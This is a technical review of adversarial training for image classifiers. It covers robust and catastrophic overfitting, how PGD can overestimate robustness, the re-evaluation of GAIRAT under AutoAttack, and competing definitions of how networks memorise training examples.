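# Limiting memorisation of training examples in adversarial training

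## Adversarial training and the ways it overfits

Adversarial training makes neural networks, especially image classifiers, more resistant to inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause a mistake. Before each update, the training procedure perturbs the images to raise the network's error on them, then fits the network to the perturbed versions. Researchers consider adversarial training one of the strongest known defences, but a network's resistance to attack on new images often peaks partway through training and then declines, while its performance on the training images keeps improving. This decline is called robust overfitting. Some explanations attribute it to the memorisation of particular training examples, and several methods try to prevent it by removing, altering, relabelling or down-weighting those examples.

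### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The unaltered original is the natural example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on natural images of handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of natural test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack altered them.

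Any claim of robustness depends on how much the attacker may change the input. The limit, called the perturbation budget ε, usually caps the change to each input value (the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation). On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel at once, each by up to 8 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Some experiments instead cap the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the ℓ2 norm).

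Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a problem with a maximisation inside a minimisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here x is a natural example, y its correct label, and 𝒟 the distribution that produces such pairs. The perturbation is δ, the network's weights are θ, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the label. 𝔼 is an average, taken in practice over the training set. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If the expression came close to zero, hardly any permitted perturbation could fool the network. Nobody can solve the inner problem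 exactly for a deep network, so every practical algorithm uses an approximate attack.

The loss is nearly always cross-entropy. A classifier assigns each class k a probability p, and these probabilities sum to 1. The usual training target is a one-hot label, which puts probability 1 on the true class and 0 on all others, so only the true class survives in the sum:

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \ln p_k = -\ln p_y$$

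where q is the target and p with the subscript y is the probability on the true class. The loss is therefore minus the natural logarithm of the true-class probability. It is 0 when the network puts all its probability on the right answer, and 2.30 when it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. To turn a loss back into a probability, one raises e to minus the loss: a loss of 0.2 means a probability of 0.82, and a loss of 1.5 means 0.22.

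The conversion matters because several methods sort training examples by a loss threshold. *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold on CIFAR-10 at 0.2 for ordinary training and 1.5 for multi-step adversarial training, and calls examples below it high-confidence. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.22, only about twice the 0.1 of an even guess, so "high-confidence" is a relative term in the adversarial case.

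### PGD training, TRADES and RS-FGSM

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. It uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then returns any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, with a budget of 8 levels, a colour value of 100 may move anywhere between 92 and 108. If the attack starts at 103 with a step size of 2, and a brighter value increases the loss at each step, the value moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection returns to 108.

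PGD training runs several such steps on each batch of images, then updates the weights once using the perturbed images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, both measured in intensity levels. Their network reached a clean accuracy (accuracy on natural test examples) of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with natural training. Its robust accuracy was 45.8% under PGD-20, a 20-step version of the attack. Robust accuracy is always measured against a specific attack, and a stronger attack may give a lower figure. The usual stricter test is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks.

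Mądry and colleagues had an empirical reason to trust PGD. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would also withstand other attacks that use only gradients. However, their restarts cannot rule out rare, much worse perturbations that gradient methods fail to find.

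Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, changed the loss itself. They split robust error into two parts: natural error, which counts natural examples the network already gets wrong, and boundary error, which counts those it gets right but which lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

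$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\right]$$

where f(x) is the network's output on the natural example and f(x′) its output on the perturbed one. The first term rewards correct answers on natural examples. The second penalises disagreement between the two outputs, whatever the label, and so pushes decision boundaries away from the data. The attack accordingly looks for the perturbation that changes the network's own prediction most. It has to start slightly away from x, because at x itself the gradient of the disagreement is zero.

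The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between the two aims. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. A larger network with a weight of 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under a 20-step attack.

Both methods are slow, because every attack step needs its own gradient computation. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the natural example, but networks that researchers trained on it tended to have no resistance to PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a random start could repair this. Their variant, usually called RS-FGSM, draws a starting perturbation η uniformly from the budget and takes one step from there:

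$$\delta = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\left(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\right)$$

An epoch (one pass through the training set) of single-step RS-FGSM training, with a step size of 10/255, takes about as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training. Wong and colleagues compared RS-FGSM with 7-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, applying the same general speed-ups to both. RS-FGSM took 12 minutes and reached 46.06% accuracy under a 50-step attack with ten restarts, while PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%. RS-FGSM's clean accuracy was about a percentage point higher.

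### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely hurts. Networks can fit their training sets perfectly and still improve on test data, so practitioners tend to train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this practice works poorly for adversarial training.

They trained networks with PGD on four image datasets: SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, its hundred-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and the far larger ImageNet. On the two CIFAR datasets they used a common recipe of 200 epochs. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, began at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test accuracy jumped to its highest value right after the first drop, then fell while robust training accuracy kept climbing.

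The table gives their results for ℓ∞ attacks, with the published error rates converted to accuracies. "Best" is the highest robust test accuracy at any checkpoint (a saved copy of the network), "last" is the average over the final five epochs, and the gap is the difference between the two. The budget was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 elsewhere.

| Dataset | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy | Gap | Clean accuracy, best to last |
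|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 89.8% to 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 86.1% to 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 52.7% to 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 63.0% to 49.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robustness fell, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The ImageNet figures call for more caution because Rice and colleagues obtained them by continuing to train published networks, and the final value varied widely from epoch to epoch. Under ℓ2 attacks, the gap was smaller on SVHN (1.2 points) and CIFAR-10 (2.7 points). TRADES did not prevent the decline, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 55.0% to 49.4%.

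The abrupt drop in learning rate does not seem to be the only cause of the decline in robust accuracy, although the timing suggests it is a cause. On SVHN, where training started from a lower rate of 0.01, robust accuracy began to fall before any drop. Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the rate gradually on CIFAR-10. This smoothed the curves, but robust accuracy still declined, and its peak was lower than with the abrupt drop. Network size did not explain the decline either. Wider networks were eventually more robust at both the best and the last checkpoint, but the gap between the two checkpoints persisted at every width.

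Rice and colleagues then tried the standard remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18. ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation penalise large weights. Cutout masks a random patch of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 images that a separate classifier has labelled. They compared these remedies with early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that scores best under attack on held-out data.

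| Remedy on CIFAR-10 | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with a validation set | 53.3% | 53.1% (selected checkpoint) |
| ℓ1 regularisation | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ℓ2 regularisation | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Semi-supervised data | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Early stopping was competitive because the other remedies, except extra data, scarcely raised peak robust accuracy. At mild settings they did not prevent the later decline, and at strong settings they constrained the network so much that it never became very robust. A method that only reduces the decline can at best return the network to its peak, and early stopping already reaches that peak by selecting a checkpoint. Rice and colleagues set aside just 1,000 training images for validation and came within 0.2 points of the best checkpoint on the test set. Extra data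 combined with early stopping raised the peak by more than six points. With extra data, final robust accuracy was low mainly because it fluctuated from one epoch to the next.

Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES, using a checkpoint from shortly after the first drop in learning rate. When Rice and colleagues also stopped plain PGD training early, it reached 57.7% under a matching 20-step attack. This suggests that much of the apparent algorithmic improvement since 2017 came from differences in when training stopped.

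These results date from 2020, but more recent work reports the same overfitting. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, start from a standard PGD run where robust test accuracy peaks at an intermediate epoch and then declines while robust training accuracy continues to rise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same pattern for a ResNet-18 under 10-step PGD training, with a spike after the drop at epoch 100 and a fall afterwards, though a thesis of that date may include older experiments. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) finds the problem with a newer optimiser, Muon, which orthogonalises weight updates. When trained against several kinds of perturbation at once, models using Muon became robust faster in the early epochs than those using the usual optimisers, but in several runs the last checkpoint was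 much weaker than the best.

### Catastrophic and natural overfitting

Single-step training can fail more drastically, through what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting, where a network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training data. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, FGSM without a random start ended with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD. RS-FGSM collapsed too when they raised its step size from 10/255 to 16/255.

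Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, describe a network that became resistant to FGSM, the attack used to train it, but to little else. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A single gradient step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is roughly linear within the perturbation budget. When the PGD accuracy collapsed, this condition no longer held. Gradients at neighbouring points were no longer aligned, and the FGSM step stopped finding harmful perturbations.

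Wong and colleagues had argued that the random start helps by exposing the network to more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every perturbation in PGD training to the corners of the permitted region, which removes that variety. Robust accuracy barely changed (50.6% against 50.5%). They proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the curvature of the loss matters less over a shorter step. Consistent with this, FGSM without a random start, with its step reduced to 7/255 and with early stopping, reached 45.35%, against 45.60% for RS-FGSM.

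On this account, the random start only adds some margin, and the experiments support this. In their tests, it raised the largest budget at which single-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Plain FGSM training can still fail this way. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), half of the unprotected CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and the fall took about 75 batches, while clean accuracy kept rising.

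Natural overfitting occurs without any attack, when a network does better on its training examples than on test examples. In the ordinary training run that Lin and colleagues examined, it appeared shortly after the first drop in learning rate, at epoch 150, and amounted to about 5 percentage points. This figure compares accuracy on two datasets at the same point in training, whereas the robust overfitting gap compares accuracy on one dataset at two points. Natural overfitting can therefore grow while test accuracy holds steady or improves.

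Robust overfitting usually follows a drop in learning rate and lowers robust accuracy by several points over tens of epochs, whereas catastrophic overfitting needs no such drop and can destroy nearly all robustness within one epoch. Rice and colleagues pointed out that a stronger attack on the training images can distinguish the two, because it immediately reveals catastrophic overfitting. A network with robust overfitting still withstands attacks on its training images and loses robustness only on new ones. Single-step training can avoid catastrophic overfitting and still suffer robust overfitting. With the step size reduced to 7/255, their FGSM network never collapsed, but its robust accuracy fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

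Lin (2025) observes in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* that researchers typically regard natural, robust and catastrophic overfitting as distinct phenomena, and differences like these explain why. Learning curves alone cannot settle whether all three nevertheless share a cause in the way networks memorise training examples.

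## How robust overfitting is measured and when a gain is false

Papers on robust overfitting usually report the best and last robust accuracy of a training run and the gap between them. A small gap does not by itself show that a defence is good, because a network that guessed at random throughout training would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 at both checkpoints and have no gap.

The invented numbers below show a less extreme case.

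| Invented example | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 53% | 46% | 7 |
| New method | 50% | 49% | 1 |

The new method cuts the gap from 7 points to 1 and finishes 3 points ahead of plain adversarial training. However, the best checkpoint from plain adversarial training gets 53%, which is more than the new method ever reaches. The method has reduced robust overfitting without producing a more robust network. The smaller gap might still be evidence about what causes the decline, although a method that only slowed learning could shrink the gap too.

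### Choosing the best checkpoint

In most of their comparisons, Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on the test set, which they acknowledged leaks test information into the choice of network. The reported best accuracy is then the maximum of many noisy measurements, so it tends to be slightly too high. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about half a percentage point from image sampling alone. The final checkpoint's accuracy involves no such selection, so choosing on the test set also slightly exaggerates the gap between the best and final accuracies.

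Choosing the checkpoint on a held-out validation set removes this bias because the test images do not affect the choice. When Rice and colleagues did this, the validation curve closely followed the test curve, and the selected checkpoint was almost as robust as the best one. Selecting on the test set therefore seems to have caused little bias in their experiment, but even a small bias matters when the reported improvement from a new method is less than one percentage point.

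Selecting checkpoints on held-out images cannot correct for a weak attack. Researchers usually select checkpoints with a quick PGD attack because a thorough one would take too long to run every epoch. If PGD fails against some checkpoints for reasons unrelated to robustness, the selection will favour those checkpoints.

### How PGD can overestimate robustness

Finding an adversarial example proves that the network fails on that image, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the network is robust there, because a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy. When accuracy holds up only because the attack missed adversarial examples that exist, the network has false robustness.

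Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified PGD's fixed step size as one of two main reasons it fails. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations at several step sizes and found that the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, below the value a better search reached. Running many iterations therefore does not guarantee a strong attack.

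The other reason is the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the scale of the network's logits. Logits are the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. With two classes, where class 1 is the true one, the probability and the gradient that PGD uses are:

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}},\qquad \nabla_x L=-(1-p_1)\,\nabla_x(z_1-z_2)$$

If a network's logits are 2 and 0, it predicts class 1 with probability 0.88, and the factor 1 − p₁ is 0.12. Multiplying every logit by 10 gives 20 and 0. This doesn't change the predicted class for any input, because multiplying by a positive constant never changes which logit is larger. Every adversarial example for the original network therefore also fools the rescaled one. However, 1 − p₁ falls to about 0.000000002. Although the gradient of the logits is ten times larger, the gradient of the loss is almost six million times smaller.

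In exact arithmetic this would not stop PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, but computers round extremely small numbers to zero. If the logits are multiplied by 100 instead, 1 − p₁ is about 10⁻⁸⁷, far below the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and the attack stays at its starting point.

With more than two classes, rescaling the logits also changes the gradient's direction. The gradient pushes the image towards every wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. If two wrong classes have logits of 1 and 0, the first gets 2.7 times as much weight as the second. If the logits are multiplied by 10, it gets about 22,000 times as much. As the logits grow, the attack therefore shifts from pushing the image towards several wrong classes to pushing it mainly towards the most likely one.

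Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence where the gradient was zero for almost every colour value, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Without this scaling, an improved version of PGD that still used cross-entropy only reduced accuracy from 81.30% (clean accuracy) to 79.67%. A combination of four attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

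### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the network withstands all of them. Its settings are fixed, so researchers cannot weaken it by tuning it badly.

The first attack, APGD-CE, is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with a step of twice the budget. At set intervals, it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. This detects networks that seem robust because an attack used a poor step size, but APGD-CE still depends on the scale of the logits.

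The second, APGD-T, uses the same search with a loss that rescaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator of the DLR loss compares the true class's logit with the largest wrong one, and the denominator is the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, the loss is −1/2. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −10/20, so the loss doesn't change. AutoAttack includes APGD-T, which uses a targeted version of this loss and aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn. Against one published CIFAR-10 defence, APGD-CE, which uses cross-entropy, left accuracy at 89.48%, while APGD-T reduced it to zero.

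FAB-T uses a linear approximation of the decision boundary to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, and it succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. Because it searches differently from the other attacks in the ensemble, it can fool the network on images they miss. Against one defence, APGD-T alone left 33.61% of images correctly classified and FAB-T alone left 31.19%, while the full ensemble left 29.35%.

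Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random changes to the image, using only the network's output scores and no gradients. It can therefore expose false robustness in networks whose gradients are uninformative. For one such network, FAB-T left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, whereas Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 points. Some decline is normal. For example, the RS-FGSM network of Wong and colleagues fell from 46.06% to 43.21% on CIFAR-10, and the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues fell from about 58% to 53.42%. A much larger drop suggests false robustness.

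AutoAttack is still the usual test in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, allows for stronger attacks by listing both each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its robust accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

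### Geometry-aware reweighting and its re-evaluation

The method GAIRAT produced a large false gain. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, where they proposed that robust overfitting occurs because training treats all examples equally. As training continues, more examples lie far from a decision boundary, where attacks on them fail. They argued that these "guarded" examples overwhelm the few "attackable" ones that could still improve the boundary, so GAIRAT gives attackable examples more weight in the loss.

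To estimate an example's distance from the boundary, GAIRAT counts the PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify it. If the count is κ and the maximum number of steps is K, one version of the weight is:

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, give GAIRAT's settings as K = 10 and λ = −1. With these settings, an example that the network misclassifies without an attack has a weight of almost 1. An example that withstands five attack steps has a weight of 0.12, and one that withstands all ten has a weight of about 0.000006. GAIRAT normalises the weights within each batch and applies them only after a period of ordinary adversarial training, because the step counts mean little before the network has learned much.

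Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a wide residual network (WRN-32-10) on CIFAR-10 and reported medians over five random seeds. PGD+, a stronger version of PGD, runs 40 steps from each of five random starts.

| Method | Clean accuracy, last | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | PGD+, best | PGD+, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.62% | 51.96% | 46.73% | 51.28% | 46.08% |
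| GAIRAT | 85.49% | 57.81% | 53.76% | 55.61% | 50.32% |

GAIRAT appeared to add 6 to 7 points of robustness under PGD-20 while lowering clean accuracy by about one point. The comparison was careful in most respects, with several seeds, both checkpoints and an early-stopped baseline. The one warning sign was that moving from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowered the last checkpoint's robust accuracy by 3.4 points for GAIRAT but only 0.7 for plain adversarial training.

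Hitaj and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then attacked GAIRAT with a version of PGD that multiplies the logits by a constant before computing the loss. With the same network, trained only on CIFAR-10, and the same perturbation budget, accuracy fell from 55% to 44%. That is lower than every robust accuracy in the table for plain adversarial training, although those were measured with the ordinary attacks.

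*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares the methods directly, averaging five runs of each on CIFAR-10. The comparison includes the paper's own reweighting method, MAIL, and three of the paper's authors had also worked on GAIRAT. In the table, CW is an attack that compares logits instead of using cross-entropy.

| Network and method | Clean | PGD-100 | APGD-CE | CW | AutoAttack |
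|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 47.70% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| ResNet-18, GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 50.95% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| ResNet-18, MAIL | 84.52% | 55.25% | 53.20% | 48.88% | 44.22% |
| WRN-32-10, plain adversarial training | 87.80% | 49.43% | 49.12% | 53.38% | 48.46% |
| WRN-32-10, GAIRAT | 86.30% | 58.74% | 55.64% | 45.57% | 40.30% |
| WRN-32-10, MAIL | 84.83% | 58.86% | 55.82% | 51.26% | 47.10% |

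On the larger network, GAIRAT's robust accuracy was 9.3 points higher than that of plain adversarial training under 100-step PGD, but 8.2 points lower under AutoAttack. On ResNet-18, it was 5.9 points higher under PGD and 11.6 points lower under AutoAttack. CW revealed the false gain, but APGD-CE, which corrects the step size and keeps the cross-entropy loss, did not. This suggests that the cross-entropy loss caused PGD to overestimate GAIRAT's robustness.

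GAIRAT's entry on RobustBench looks much better, at 59.64% under AutoAttack, but Hitaj and colleagues point out that this network was trained with additional data. The next entry, an earlier method that also uses extra data, reaches 59.53% with the same architecture, so reweighting seems to have contributed very little.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conceded that GAIRAT works better against some attacks than others, and argued that a defence trained on one attack can't be expected to stop every other. That argument is reasonable for new kinds of image change, such as rotations, but weaker for AutoAttack, which stays within the perturbation budget GAIRAT was trained for. The min-max objective covers every perturbation in that budget.

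### Why reweighted and rescaled losses are vulnerable

Multiplying an example's loss by a weight scales its gradient by the same factor. In ordinary adversarial training, cross-entropy keeps raising the true class's logit relative to the others even after the network classifies the example correctly. When the weight is close to zero, this effect almost disappears, and the logits may end up only slightly apart. PGD then moves the input towards several wrong classes at once and often fails, while an attack that concentrates on the nearest wrong class can succeed. This mechanism is an inference, but it fits the success of the rescaled attack. Hitaj and colleagues also blame GAIRAT's rescaling of the loss, which they say biases the network towards certain examples. Fakorede and colleagues suggest that reweighting leaves too little weight on the less vulnerable examples.

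Wang and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the step count. On one image, PGD stalled after about 14 steps and still had not fooled the network after 50, so by step count the example looked very safe. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size fooled the network at step 15. MAIL replaces the count with a continuous measure, the probability of the true class minus that of the most likely wrong class. It recovered most of the robustness GAIRAT lost under AutoAttack, but still did no better than plain adversarial training.

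Reweighting can work in other settings. When Wang and colleagues applied it to TRADES on a ResNet-18, their own weights raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.10% to 50.60%, while weights based on step counts reduced it to 44.40%. On the larger network, their weights raised accuracy by only half a point. Fakorede and colleagues add a constant to every weight so that no example's influence disappears, and report better results than GAIRAT and MAIL under strong attacks.

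The same concern applies to methods that limit memorisation, since many of them reduce the influence of examples the network already fits. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) proposes loss scaling, among other methods. Both loss scaling and removing examples altogether reduce accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Checks for claims about memorisation

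A claim that limiting memorisation improves robustness should therefore rest on AutoAttack or on an adaptive attack, which is one designed against the particular defence, such as the rescaled PGD attack on GAIRAT. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a 2019 checklist that includes using adaptive attacks, using a diverse set of attacks, and confirming that each attack has converged.

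The attack software also needs checking. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) warns that many robustness tests rely on unverified code and unequal amounts of computation. Its benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also notes that robust accuracy is sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving" and cites evidence that even TRADES can hide its gradients at certain batch sizes, learning rates and trade-off weights. A modified version of a sound method is therefore not guaranteed to be sound.

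A strong attack such as AutoAttack should be run on both the best and the last checkpoint, because if the gap between them closes under PGD, the reason may be that PGD fails more often on the last checkpoint. Clean accuracy should be reported with each result, since a method can gain robustness by losing accuracy on natural examples. Several seeds are needed when differences are small. On ResNet-18, MAIL trailed plain adversarial training by 0.7 points under AutoAttack, but the standard deviation of the plain runs was 0.5, so the two may be equally robust.

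The baseline should be plain adversarial training with early stopping, using the same network, data and attack, and each method's checkpoint should be chosen on held-out images. Robustness on the training examples should also be tested with a stronger attack than the one used in training. Researchers often infer memorisation from a low adversarial training loss, but the loss may also be low because the training attack failed.

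## What it means for a network to memorise a training example

Researchers use "memorisation" for at least three things: a network's ability to fit labels that follow no pattern, the dependence of a prediction on one training example, and a sudden gain in confidence late in training. Each has its own test, and a positive result on one does not imply a positive result on the others.

### Fitting random labels

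Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one. The new labels had nothing to do with the images, so a network could fit them only by memorising them. A small Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it also reached 100% on the training images, but 85.75% on test images. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

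The same work includes a proof that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples with d input values each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 colour values each, so 103,072 parameters would be enough, and the Inception network had about 1.6 million.

This test measures capacity, which is whether a network and its training procedure can memorise a whole dataset. It doesn't show whether a network memorises any examples when the labels are true, or which ones. But as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues, the result does rule out the explanation that networks do well on new images because they can only represent simple rules. Fitting random labels also isn't purely memorisation. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), training on random labels sometimes helped networks learn a later task, because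 they had also learned properties of the images.

### Feldman's leave-one-out score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation for a single example. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S and its i-th example, with input x and label y, the score is:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

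The first term is the probability that a network h trained on the whole dataset predicts the example's label. The second is the same probability for a network trained without that example. Both probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. The invented numbers below show how the score behaves.

| Invented training image | Correct when included | Correct when left out | Score |
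|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | 99% | 97% | 0.02 |
| Dog of a very unusual breed | 98% | 23% | 0.75 |
| Cat with the label "dog" | 96% | 1% | 0.95 |

Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when its score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. A left-out example is like any other test example for a network trained without it, so the average score equals the expected difference between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.25.

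Computing the score directly is impractical because estimating it to within a standard deviation of 0.1 for 50,000 examples would take about 5 million training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, then compared the networks trained with a given example to those trained without it. They trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100, so the training data included any given example for about 2,800 networks and left it out for about 1,200.

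The score cannot distinguish a rare but correctly labelled image from a mislabelled one, since both score highly. *APEX* (2026) points out that the effect on robustness depends on which kind the network has memorised. The score can also miss memorisation of near-duplicates, because removing one copy leaves the other in the training set. Finally, the score depends on the training algorithm, so scores from natural training may not hold for adversarial training.

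### Confidence gained late in training

Lin and colleagues describe a third sense, over-memorisation, in which a network suddenly becomes highly confident on certain training examples late in training. Detecting this jump requires only each example's loss over a single training run. The timing alone doesn't show whether the network memorised the example or finally learned a general feature that would also help on new images. Only training without the example can distinguish the two.

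*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) compared the two measures on 150 CIFAR-100 images and found a moderate to high correlation. The later in training a network began to classify an image correctly and consistently from then on, the higher the image's leave-one-out score tended to be. The scores were noisy because they came from single training runs, and a correlation of this size leaves many exceptions.

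### Adversarial training on random labels

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) repeated the random-label test with adversarial training, which is harder because the network must assign the random label to every permitted perturbation of an image as well as to the image itself. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and measured robust accuracy under 10-step PGD.

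PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images with true labels. When the labels were random, PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES fitted nearly all of them. The table gives the results for TRADES without regularisation.

| Labels | Clean training accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
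| True | 99.73% | 99.65% | 77.53% | 37.47% |
| Random | 99.80% | 99.55% | 9.79% | 0.15% |

The two methods differed in the same way on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures, and under ℓ2 attacks. Larger networks, other optimisers and single-step attacks did not make PGD training converge. Reducing the perturbation budget to 1/255 did, but training still failed at 2/255 and above.

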